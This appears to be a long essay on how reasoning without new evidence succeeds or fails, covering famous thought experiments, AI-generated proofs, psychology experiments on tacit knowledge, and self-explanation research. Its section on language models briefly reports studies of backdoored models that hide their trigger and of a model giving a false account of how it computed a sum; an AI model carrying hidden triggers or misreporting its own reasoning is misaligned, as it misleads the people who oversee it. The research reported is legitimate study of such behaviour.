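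Brown thinks that Galileo gained knowledge of nature a priori, without relying on experience. Nobody collected new data between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's, and the result isn't a truth of logic, since the speed of falling bodies might have depended on their colour. The same reasoning rules out any theory on which speed increases with a quantity that adds up when bodies are joined, such as volume, and this conclusion goes far beyond anything anyone has observed. Brown suggests that people can sometimes grasp laws of nature in a way similar to how Gödel believed mathematicians perceive mathematical objects, by an intuition rather like eyesight.

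John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, replies that pure thought can only transform what people already know. On his view, a thought experiment is an ordinary argument told as a story, usually with some premises unstated, and whatever it teaches about the world comes from its premises. He has rewritten many thought experiments as plain arguments and doubts that anyone will find one he can't rewrite. If thought experiments gave us some other way of gaining knowledge, he argues, it would be odd if they could establish only what arguments can.

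Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones supports Norton's view. To reach the general conclusion, people must first rule out colour and material as influences on falling speed, which they do by watching things fall. Brown's generalisation about additive quantities is true, but it is a mathematical claim about what would follow if speed depended on such a quantity alone. It doesn't establish which quantities affect speed in nature.

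Stuart (2016), in *Norton and the logic of thought experiments*, objects that by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never fundamentally justifies a thought experiment. Galileo's argument about falling bodies has the same form in air as in a vacuum, though its conclusion holds only in a vacuum. Norton can answer that the difference lies in a premise, but then judging a thought experiment is mostly a matter of finding and checking its premises.

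Norton also makes the stronger claim that people who perform a thought experiment are carrying out an argument, and he accepts that this is partly a question for psychology. Tamar Gendler disagreed in *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment* (1998). A stubborn Aristotelian can say that two stones joined by a string are still two bodies, so their weights don't combine, and that only a solid lump counts as one. He would then have to say that if someone glued the stones together, their speed would change as the glue set. This position is logically consistent. Gendler thinks people reject it because picturing the stones brings out their tacit beliefs and leads them to reorganise their other beliefs around them. A list of premises alone might not have had that effect.

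An argument by the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin, which Brown also discusses, shows how tacit knowledge can enter an argument. A chain lies over a ridge with one steep side and one gentle side, both frictionless, and it is hard to tell whether the chain will slide. Stevin adds links that hang below the ridge and join the two ends to form a loop. If the loop slid, each link would take the place of the next, so the sliding would never stop. The hanging links pull equally on both ends, so if the loop stays still, the original chain does too. The physicist Ernst Mach said that people reject the endless motion because of "instinctive knowledge", picked up from experience and perhaps never put into words. Stevin's argument makes some of this knowledge explicit. Norton can call it an unstated premise, and then he and Gendler disagree mainly about how people come to use it.

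Thomas Kuhn, in *A Function for Thought Experiments* (1964), held that a thought experiment can expose a conflict in a person's concepts. He used another of Galileo's examples, in which one ball drops straight down while another slides down a smooth slope from the same height. The first ball seems faster because it arrives sooner, but both arrive at the same speed. Aristotelians had used "faster" in both senses without noticing. This would have caused no trouble in a world where everything moved at a constant speed, so discovering the conflict taught them about the world as well as the word. "Heavier" is also ambiguous. Tying a cork to a lead ball increases the total weight but lowers the overall density, so an Aristotelian who had meant density all along could have escaped Galileo's contradiction.

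### Einstein's rotating disc

In 1912 Einstein used a thought experiment about a spinning disc while developing general relativity, his theory of gravity. Norton reconstructs it as an argument that begins with an observer on the disc measuring it with short rods.

1. On a disc at rest, the circumference is π times the diameter.
2. According to special relativity, a moving rod is shorter along its direction of motion but no narrower.
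3. Rods along the diameter move sideways, so they keep their length.
4. Rods around the rim move lengthwise, so they shrink and more of them fit.
5. So the observer finds a circumference of more than π times the diameter, which Euclid's geometry does not allow.

If the rim moves at 60% of the speed of light, the rods there shrink to 80% of their length, and the observer measures a circumference of about 3.93 diameters.

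Einstein could not have found these premises by reflection. The first is a fact about ordinary discs, and special relativity rested on experiments with light and electricity. To connect the result with gravity, he also needed the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had already tested on various materials with a very sensitive balance. If bodies fell at different rates, the effects of gravity in a small region would not look like those of acceleration.

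Others reasoned about the same disc and got different answers. Joseph Petzold treated it as a set of nested rings that shrink around their length but not across, which makes the circumference less than π diameters. Vladimir Varićak imagined copying marks on the disc, all at one instant, onto tracing paper that does not spin, and got a circumference of exactly π diameters. Norton uses such conflicts to test theories of thought experiments, since a good theory should explain how the mistaken side went wrong. He advises looking for a false premise or a bad inference.

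Petzold assumed that the rings of a spinning disc would shrink as loose rods do. But to an observer beside the disc, a ring's circumference cannot shrink while its diameter stays the same, so its material has to stretch. Varićak's paper describes what that observer would measure, which was not the question. Both mistakes could be found without an experiment. The finished theory, general relativity, did need an external check, and in 1915 Einstein found that it accounted for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

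### Derivations that failed

In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), René Descartes derived seven rules of collision. He started from God's unchanging nature, which he thought guaranteed that the total of size times speed, ignoring direction, always stays the same. Suppose a moving ball hits one at rest. His rules imply that

- if the moving ball is very slightly smaller, it bounces back at full speed and the other ball does not move;
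- if the balls are equal, it bounces back with three quarters of its speed and the other moves off with one quarter;
- if it is very slightly larger, the two move on together at about half its speed.

Anyone who has played marbles has seen a small marble move a bigger one, which contradicts Descartes's rules of collision. He answered that the rules were for perfectly hard bodies isolated from everything else. The 1647 French edition of his *Principles of Philosophy* added that people should trust reason over their senses even if experience seemed to show the opposite, so he had given up checking his rules against the observations that would have corrected him.

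Two other objections needed no experiment. Gottfried Leibniz objected that a tiny change in size should not produce such a large change in the result. Christiaan Huygens, in the 1650s, used the principle that collisions follow the same rules on a smoothly moving boat as on the bank. Under Descartes' rules, a ball that hits another twice its size, at rest on the bank, bounces back at full speed and leaves the large ball where it was. Seen from a boat that keeps pace with the small ball before the collision, the small ball starts at rest and the large one comes towards it. After the collision, the large ball carries on at the same speed and the small one moves ahead of it at twice that speed. But under Descartes' rule for a large ball hitting a small one at rest, the two move on together at two thirds of the large ball's original speed. So his rules conflict once the boat principle is added.

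Huygens kept one of Descartes's seven rules of collision, that equal balls meeting at equal speeds bounce back at those speeds, and used the thought experiment of a collision on a moving boat to work out correct rules for unequal balls. Christopher Wren reached equivalent rules and, according to Newton, demonstrated them to the Royal Society with pendulums.

The belief that physical space must be Euclidean had much better support, because every measurement agreed with it. Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that geometry describes the form in which people must perceive space, so its truths are certain before any measurement. The weak point was Euclid's parallel postulate, which in its modern form says that through a point off a line there is exactly one parallel to it. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to derive it from his other axioms. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed it was false,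 hoping for a contradiction, and proved a series of strange theorems that made up much of a new geometry. He thought he had refuted the assumption, because he found the results repugnant to the nature of a straight line.

Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published the new geometry as legitimate. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that it is consistent if Euclid's is, so logic does not require space to be Euclidean. Measurements of light and radio signals passing near the Sun later agreed with general relativity, according to which space there is not quite Euclidean.

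There were some warning signs of these failures before observation exposed them. Descartes' rules conflicted with another principle that his contemporaries had good reason to accept, and every attempt to prove the parallel postulate had failed. People's confidence did not distinguish the failures from the successes, since Kant was as sure of Euclid's geometry as Galileo was that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship would land at its foot.

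Sometimes thinkers had no warning that one of their premises was false. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. Either it flies through or something beyond the edge stops it. Since something lies beyond the supposed edge in both cases, he concluded that space has no edge and is infinite. As Brown says, people have since learned to conceive of a space that is finite but has no edge, as a circle is in one dimension. Lucretius had assumed that whatever has no edge goes on forever. He could hardly have listed this as a premise to check, because nobody had yet described an alternative.

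We can't tell from these cases how often such arguments succeed. Philosophers mostly discuss a small stock of famous examples, as *Thought Experiments in Science* notes, and many of those are famous because they came out right. Galileo also argued that the Earth's motion causes the tides, but people retell that argument much less often. His theory implied one high tide a day, and he had to explain the second by the shape of the seabed and coasts. The physicist Pierre Duhem wanted science to forbid thought experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*. That would have ruled out Einstein's disc, but a fair estimate of how reliable thought experiments are would have to include the forgotten ones.

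### Machine proofs in 2026

A mathematical theorem needs no evidence beyond a derivation from the axioms. Experts' expectations can still be wrong, as the history of matrix multiplication shows. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. The lowest possible exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributes such opinions to "a sense of how the world should be".

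On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows would take a hundred million operations if the exponent were 2, a billion if it were 9/4 and a trillion if it were 3.

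OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs that it works. The November paper proves that no method can do better. It assumes that a better method exists and shows how to use it to compress certain networks repeatedly. These networks test whether all the items in a list are different, and a separate theorem limits how far they can be compressed. Repeated compression would break that limit, so no better method can exist. OpenAI also used Lean, the proof-checking program, to write out the proof that the exponent is 9/4. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that a fresh build of that proof passed two independent checkers. Such checks matter because in October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts that it had not put into Lean, after a sign error came to light.

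*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) recounts how two outside readers, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir, noticed that the paper's theorem about lists also answers a question from the 1970s, which OpenAI had not pointed out. The theorem implies that a circuit of simple logic gates that tests a list for repeats must grow faster than in proportion to the list. Earlier proofs had established only proportional growth for problems of this kind. Go Check Yourself then wrote the step from networks to circuits in Lean. An AI had derived the main ingredient and OpenAI had published it, but Williams and Zamir saw what followed because they knew the old question.

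The other proof concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, made with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after confirming four things:

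1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several separate programs accept the proof.

Experts had to read the definitions to judge whether each formula matched what mathematicians mean, since no program can tell. Two of the proof-checking programs come with a proof that they never accept an invalid proof, but that proof assumes set theory, so even here people rely on something they have not checked.

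Both answers followed from axioms that mathematicians had accepted for about a century. Thousands of published results had assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them became unconditional at once. But the machines had more than the axioms to start from. Alpöge's argument builds on a method that had already been used to prove a related hypothesis, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. The two proofs are good evidence that accepted mathematics had large consequences within reach that nobody had drawn, but we can infer little from them about how far a reasoner could get with the axioms alone.

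Proving a theorem is different from understanding it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medalists had warned of this kind of gap between proof and understanding in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could rarely do it without new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying and teaching.

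In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by subtracting neighbouring cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those have differences 12, 18 and 24, and the next are 6 and 6. He found that repeated differences of nth powers always reach a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n. He proved neither this nor Fermat's theorem, but the work helped him understand polynomials much better when he later studied them. A finished proof from a machine would not have given him that understanding. He didn't sign the letter because some mathematicians, himself among them, care about solving problems for its own sake, and he didn't want to tell them their attitude was wrong.

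Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already accept a classification of the finite simple groups whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb, and a "village" of them may have to interpret what AI produces. Interpreting the faster way of multiplying matrices took less than a month, and Amir Shpilka had published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) by 27 October. Alpöge expects people to greatly simplify the Riemann proof too, but that work has barely begun.

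## Experiments on what skilled people can put into words

A program can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone can explain it. Similarly, people can demonstrate many ordinary skills without being able to explain them fully. A patient's recovery is evidence that the surgeon operates well, even if the surgeon cannot describe everything she did. Psychologists have tried to measure how much skilled people can explain, mostly by comparing what they do with their own accounts of it.

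### Reasons for choosing stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

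In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning a pair that hinted at an answer, as "ocean" and "moon" hint at "Tide", doubled how often students gave that answer, from 10% to 20% on average. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all the students could still recall nearly all of them.

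Some of these explanations may have been right. If 20 of 100 students gave the expected answer and 10 would have given it anyway, the word pair made no difference to about half of those 20. But a student cannot tell which half he is in, because he cannot observe what he would have said without the pair. Even the experimenters could only estimate the effect for the group, by comparing its answers with those of students who had not learned that pair.

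People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who were shown it only afterwards predicted that it would have affected them in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on general beliefs about what moves readers. If so, reading the full scene gave the first group no special insight into their own reactions.

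The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers may have known that position swayed them but been too embarrassed to admit it. Since the questions came after the choice, the studies don't show that people trained to watch their own thinking couldn't do better.

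*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs, hesitated and settled on the last one, without knowing why it looked better. This does limit what the stocking experiment shows, but someone who wants to improve her judgement by reflection needs to know the causes too. She can't correct for the effect of position if she doesn't know about it.

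### Running a sugar factory

The shoppers were not exercising any special skill. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people who were learning to control simulated systems on a computer. One was a sugar factory, in which the player chooses how many workers to employ and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it:

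Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Here Wₜ is the current number of workers in hundreds, Pₜ is the resulting output in thousands of tons, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output. Output always stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons, and on about two thirds of turns the computer also randomly raises or lowers it by 1,000. The player sees the results but not the rule, which is harder to guess than it looks. Ignoring the random changes, if output is 6,000 tons and she employs 800 workers, it rises to 10,000, then drops back to 6,000 if she keeps the same number of workers.

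Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, much as Ryle's chess pupil could learn maxims without playing any better. Instruction did improve control when people also talked aloud as they worked, but talking aloud without instruction improved neither control nor answers.

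Berry and Broadbent also found that the people who controlled the systems best tended to answer questions worst. This encouraged the idea that people have two ways of learning, one of them unconscious, which can interfere with each other. Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A player who has reached 9,000 tons can keep employing 900 workers and will see the same few results until the random changes carry her off target. A player who keeps missing sees many more of the 144 combinations of workforce and previous output, and the questions could be about any of them.

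Two experiments tested this, the first on 38 students in Bonn. As predicted, people who controlled the factory better came across fewer different combinations, and people who came across more combinations answered more questions correctly, though both effects depended on the conditions. The Bonn students averaged about 5 right answers out of 12, while guessing at random would have given at most 3, so they could state something about the factory.

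This is a good explanation of why the best controllers gave the worst answers, but it doesn't explain why instruction failed to help people run the factory. Control and explicit knowledge therefore still seem to be separate. Dienes and Berry (1997) say that people can learn to reach a target without being able to describe *freely* how they decide. They describe similar results with artificial grammars, where people learn to sort examples by rules they cannot fully state. The word "freely" matters because someone who leaves a fact out of an open description might still supply it in answer to the right question.

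### What surgeons leave out

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods meant for asking those questions. An interviewer typically goes through a procedure step by step with an expert, asking what the expert looks for, what she decides and what would make her do something else.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a test with three experts who taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a list of 46 steps, which they had compiled by interviewing three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out

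- 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge (71%);
- 14 of the 27 actions (51%);
- 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%).

The experts explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only 3.6 of the 27. In later interviews, the same experts described 20 of the 46 steps without help and 31 with prompting.

So about a quarter of the steps were explicit knowledge that the experts could state but had not thought to mention. The 15 steps that were still missing are better candidates for tacit knowledge, although an expert may also have skipped a step because she performs the operation differently. The count of tacit steps could also be too low, because the list came from what other surgeons said in interviews and leaves out whatever no surgeon can put into words.

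In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a tube that carries blood past a damaged stretch of artery in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids, and one had a structured interview. The nine surgeons who weren't interviewed omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate, but because only one surgeon was interviewed, some of the difference may be due to her rather than the method.

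Both studies suggest that experts are especially likely to omit decisions, perhaps because a practised surgeon no longer experiences them as decisions. A trainee who copies the visible movements would not learn when to make them. The natural external check on whether the recovered steps are the right ones is how well trainees perform after learning them. Courses based on such interviews have generally done well in comparisons with other courses, but the comparisons are few and their results vary a lot.

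### Describing a face

Polanyi's pianist lost track of the piece when she attended to her fingers, so putting a skill into words might sometimes damage it. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler tested a related possibility with memory for faces. They showed people a video of a staged bank robbery, then had some of them write a description of the robber while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a line-up. This effect is called *verbal overshadowing*.

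Later studies often found a smaller effect, and some critics suspected that it was not real. According to APS's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*, 31 laboratories repeated the experiment, and 22 of them then repeated it again with different timing. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, explains that the second round was the result of a mistake. The first plan, which he had approved, put the description at the wrong point in the experiment, and nobody noticed until that round was nearly finished. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) gives the results of both rounds:

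| Experiment | When people described the robber | When they saw the line-up | Drop in correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes after the video | Right after describing him | 25 points |
| First round | Right after the video | 20 minutes after describing him | 4 points |
| Second round | 20 minutes after the video | Right after describing him | 16 points |

The effect is therefore real but smaller than it first seemed, and it depends heavily on timing. The delay before the description and the delay between the description and the line-up both changed between the two rounds, so we can't tell which one matters. If the harm comes from describing a face just before the line-up, it may wear off, and police could hold the line-up later. The problem is more serious if the harm comes from describing a face some time after seeing it, since witnesses rarely give their descriptions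 at once.

It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged anyone's memory. In the replications, people who described him were more likely to say that he was not in the line-up, but no more likely to pick the wrong man. They may have remembered him about as well as the others did but become more cautious, perhaps because they had just found out how little they could say about his face.

### Children who get worse before they get better

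In these experiments, people describe what they know because someone asks them to. Karmiloff-Smith thought that children, after mastering a skill, put it into more explicit forms without anyone asking. She called this *representational redescription*. Her 1986 version of the theory has four levels, from procedure to verbal report. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* adds that the lower levels remain available, so a child can use whichever level suits the task.

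Thomas and Johnson (2025), in *Introduction*, describe the evidence she drew on. French-speaking children begin to use the right words for "the", "a" and "my" between the ages of four and five. Later they start to correct their own mistakes, and later still they can explain their choices. One eight-year-old's explanation for saying "the book" was that only one of the objects was a book. This order makes sense if children can use their knowledge to check their own speech before they can use it to talk about that speech.

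Karmiloff-Smith also asked children to draw a person who does not exist. Those aged four to six changed the size or shape of the parts but drew them in their usual order. Those aged eight to ten moved parts around or used parts from animals. To test whether the younger children simply lacked ideas, she asked eight more of them to draw a man with two heads. Seven of the eight drew a second head and then gave it a complete second body, with arms and legs. They seemed able to run their man-drawing procedure twice but not to repeat one part of it.

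Her most striking example came from an experiment with blocks. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder, in *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, watched 44 Geneva schoolchildren, aged about four to nine, try to balance blocks across a narrow metal bar, and saw 23 of them again a year later. Some blocks balanced at the middle. Others had a visible weight at one end, or metal hidden inside. Thomas and Johnson summarise the results by age:

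1. Children of four and five succeeded by feel. They moved a block along the bar, letting go and catching it, until it stayed up.
2. Children of six and seven believed that things balance in the middle. They kept starting there, even with unevenly weighted blocks, and made more errors than the younger children.
3. Children of eight and nine stopped to consider the weight first. They succeeded again and could explain that a block is sometimes heavier on one side.

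A weighted block that balances off-centre is a success to a four-year-old, but to a six-year-old it is also evidence against her theory that everything balances in the middle. The theory makes her worse at the task for a while, but it applies to blocks she has never touched, and she can discover if it is wrong. Each time she lets go of a block, the bar provides an external check, without which she could have gone on believing the theory.

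The ages are approximate. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder also had 22 of the children build toy railways, and found that a child might be testing a theory in one task while just trying to succeed in the other. This counts against a general change in children's thinking at age six. Karmiloff-Smith eventually gave up her particular set of levels. But the pattern of getting worse and then better also appears in children's speech. Many say "thought" correctly at first, then "thinked" once they have learned the regular past-tense rule, and then "thought" again.

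### Reasons made up afterwards

In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that people can learn from their own behaviour by making up reasons for it. Instinct, habit and custom guide much of what people do, and each may carry useful information from natural selection, past rewards or other people's experience. Someone who asks what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them, can turn some of that information into a form she can reason with. Cushman gives the example of a boy who checks his shoe because his family does, and then says that he is looking for spiders. If he decides that shoes may contain spiders, he can start checking his gloves as well.

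Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show how this can fail. The stockings were identical, so a shopper who concluded that the right-hand pair was better made had learned something false. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have been following a habit of looking at everything before choosing. That habit is often sensible, but the shopper drew a different lesson. Even when behaviour contains useful information, the made-up reason also has to identify that information.

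Their study of a college teacher with a European accent found a worse error. Students watched him act either warm and enthusiastic or cold and rigid. Most who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Those who disliked him said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less, but the experiment shows that disliking him had made them dislike those traits. Someone who believed the students' explanation might avoid other people with the same accent.

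Cushman's argument is therefore most convincing for behaviour with a long history of feedback. A surgeon who invents a reason for a step she has performed a thousand times is more likely to be right than a shopper who invents one for a choice she has made for the first time. The surgeon's reason is still only a hypothesis, and surgeons have sometimes followed useless customs for generations. To test it, she would have to look for cases where acting on the reason would mean departing from the habit, and see how the patients do.

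### Language models describing themselves

People's reports about themselves are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what made them act. Researchers can check a language model's reports more reliably, since they can train a disposition into the model and then see whether its descriptions of itself match.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models on examples that showed one kind of behaviour, such as choosing risky options over safe ones, but never described it in words. Models trained to choose risky options then described themselves as inclined to take risks, and models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. Some models had a *backdoor*, meaning they behaved differently when a certain trigger appeared in the user's message. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default could not state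 the trigger.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences, such as counting quiet twice as much as natural light. When they asked the models how much weight each feature carried, the answers were fairly accurate. Further training in answering such questions made the answers more accurate, including for choices that this training had not covered.

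Common sense could explain the answers of Nisbett and Wilson's readers, because people who had not read the passage gave the same ones. The models' preferences were random, so nobody could guess them from common sense, and the models' answers must have depended on what they had learned. This doesn't establish that the models observed their own decisions. Training on risky choices might change both how a model chooses and how it describes itself, without the description being based on the choices.

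Models can also give false accounts of how they reach an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens. People explain addition this way in the texts the model learned from, but the model had not added the numbers this way itself.

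The explanation is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, since anyone can follow the steps and get the same result. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel uses chatbots to investigate this difference between clarifying a claim and *confabulating*, which means inventing an explanation without realising it. Other philosophers, notably Hilary Kornblith, have stressed how badly reflection can mislead people about their own thinking. Nagel argues that we can identify the conditions under which this happens, and that being able to explain their reasoning helps people, or machines, share the work of solving a hard problem.

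An explanation can help even when it doesn't accurately describe how an answer was produced, as in an exchange with GPT-4 that Lombrozo quotes. The model first answered that 420 is not 60% of 700, then wrote out the calculation, got 420 and corrected its answer. The calculation probably reveals little about where the wrong answer came from, but it exposed the mistake, and a reader with a calculator could have found it the same way. A shopper's remark that the last pair of stockings feels softer can also be useful, because a friend can feel all four pairs and tell her that they are the same.

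## Experiments on learning by explaining and reflecting

People can learn from giving explanations as well as from hearing them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly by asking students to explain things to themselves while they study.

### Explaining a textbook to oneself

A physics textbook works through a problem about a weight hanging from three strings that meet at a knot. One step is to add up the forces on the knot, but the book doesn't explain why. A reader can work out that all three strings pull on the knot and that, because it isn't moving, their pulls must cancel out. Explaining to oneself something that the material leaves unsaid is called *self-explanation*.

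Chi, Bassok and colleagues used this problem in *Self-Explanations*, a 1989 study. Eight students spent between 8 and 29 hours over several weeks learning mechanics from the textbook. They had to master three background chapters before starting the one about forces. Then they studied three worked examples and could say after each line what they understood by it, though they often said nothing.

A later paper, *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* by Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), summarises the results. The four students who did best on the problems afterwards, with an average score of 82%, had given about 15 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had given about 3 per example. *The Content of Self-Explanations* reports that students produced such explanations in two main ways: by applying a principle from earlier in the chapter to the line they were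 reading, and by generalising from the example. The first is a modest case of reasoning from first principles, since the students already had the principle and only had to see that it applied.

With eight students and no control group, the study couldn't show that explaining helped anyone. Perhaps the better students just had more to say. So Chi and colleagues ran an experiment with 24 eighth-graders, who read 101 sentences about the heart and blood vessels, each on its own sheet. Fourteen had to explain what each sentence meant, and the other ten read the passage twice. One girl read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. She said that the septum was "like a wall" and kept the blood from getting mixed up. Neither idea was stated in the sentences she had read.

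Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 among the others. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions was how a snake bite on the ankle can kill someone quickly if the venom paralyses muscles. A student could answer it by combining the passage's description of blood circulating in a closed loop with the fact that the heart is a muscle.

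Two features of the experiment make the comparison less fair. The second reading was meant to even out the study time, but the students who explained took 2 hours and 5 minutes on average and the others 1 hour and 6 minutes. The experimenter also asked the explainers what each of 22 parts of the system was for. Many of the harder test questions depended on knowing this, so her questions may have drawn their attention to what they would need for the test.

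Four students who explained a great deal gave 87 explanations each on average, of which 61 were correct. Although about three in ten of their explanations were wrong, all four ended up with a correct overall picture of the circulation. They had a text in front of them, however, and a later sentence could contradict an earlier guess. Someone reasoning without a text would have to find her mistakes without that help.

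### The pooled results

Later studies have tried self-explanation with many subjects and age groups. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, combined 69 results from 5,917 learners. To compare tests with different marking schemes, Bisra used a standard measure of the size of an effect:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of the learners who had to explain, M₂ is the average score of the others, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. The full calculation includes a small correction for sample size. The overall result was g = 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who had to explain did better than about 71% of the others.

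The size of the advantage depended on what the other learners were doing:

| What the comparison group received | Results | Learners | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra explanation | 41 | 3,141 | 0.67 |
| A ready-made explanation | 6 | 573 | 0.35 |
| Another study technique | 7 | 516 | 0.30 |

Producing an explanation seems to have a benefit beyond adding information that the textbook left out. Learners who were given ready-made explanations did worse on average than those who explained the material to themselves, even though ready-made explanations supply the missing information and are more likely to be correct. This comparison is based on only six results, though, and some individual studies found that ready-made explanations were just as good.

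Hints in the prompts don't seem to account for the benefit either. In 22 of the results, researchers used general prompts such as "explain the last paragraph", which contain no information about the subject. These worked about as well as prompts that named a particular point to explain. In Bisra's own online experiment with 126 people, general prompts led to better short answers than specific prompts or no prompts.

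Some of the measured benefit may come from spending extra time rather than from explaining, but most of the studies did not report how long each group spent. The effect was 0.72 where the learners who explained took longer, and 0.41 in the five results where both groups took about the same time. The difference could be due to chance, but 0.41 is probably the better estimate of the effect of explaining alone. Unpublished studies that found no effect could also have inflated the average. Bisra calculated that it would take 274 such studies to bring the average below 0.1, so they are unlikely to account for the whole effect, though it may be somewhat exaggerated.

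Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate benefits on tests given straight after the lesson, but much more limited evidence of benefits in ordinary classrooms or after a delay.

In *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied why worked examples help. They analysed the work of 115 university students on six statistics problems. About half of the students had worked solutions, and all of them had to justify their answers in writing. The researchers scored these explanations and estimated how much of the benefit of the worked solutions came from better explanations. For a student with average prior knowledge, it was 0.43 marks on a 26-mark test. The estimate was higher for students who knew less at the start, and the researchers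 could not detect an effect for those who knew most.

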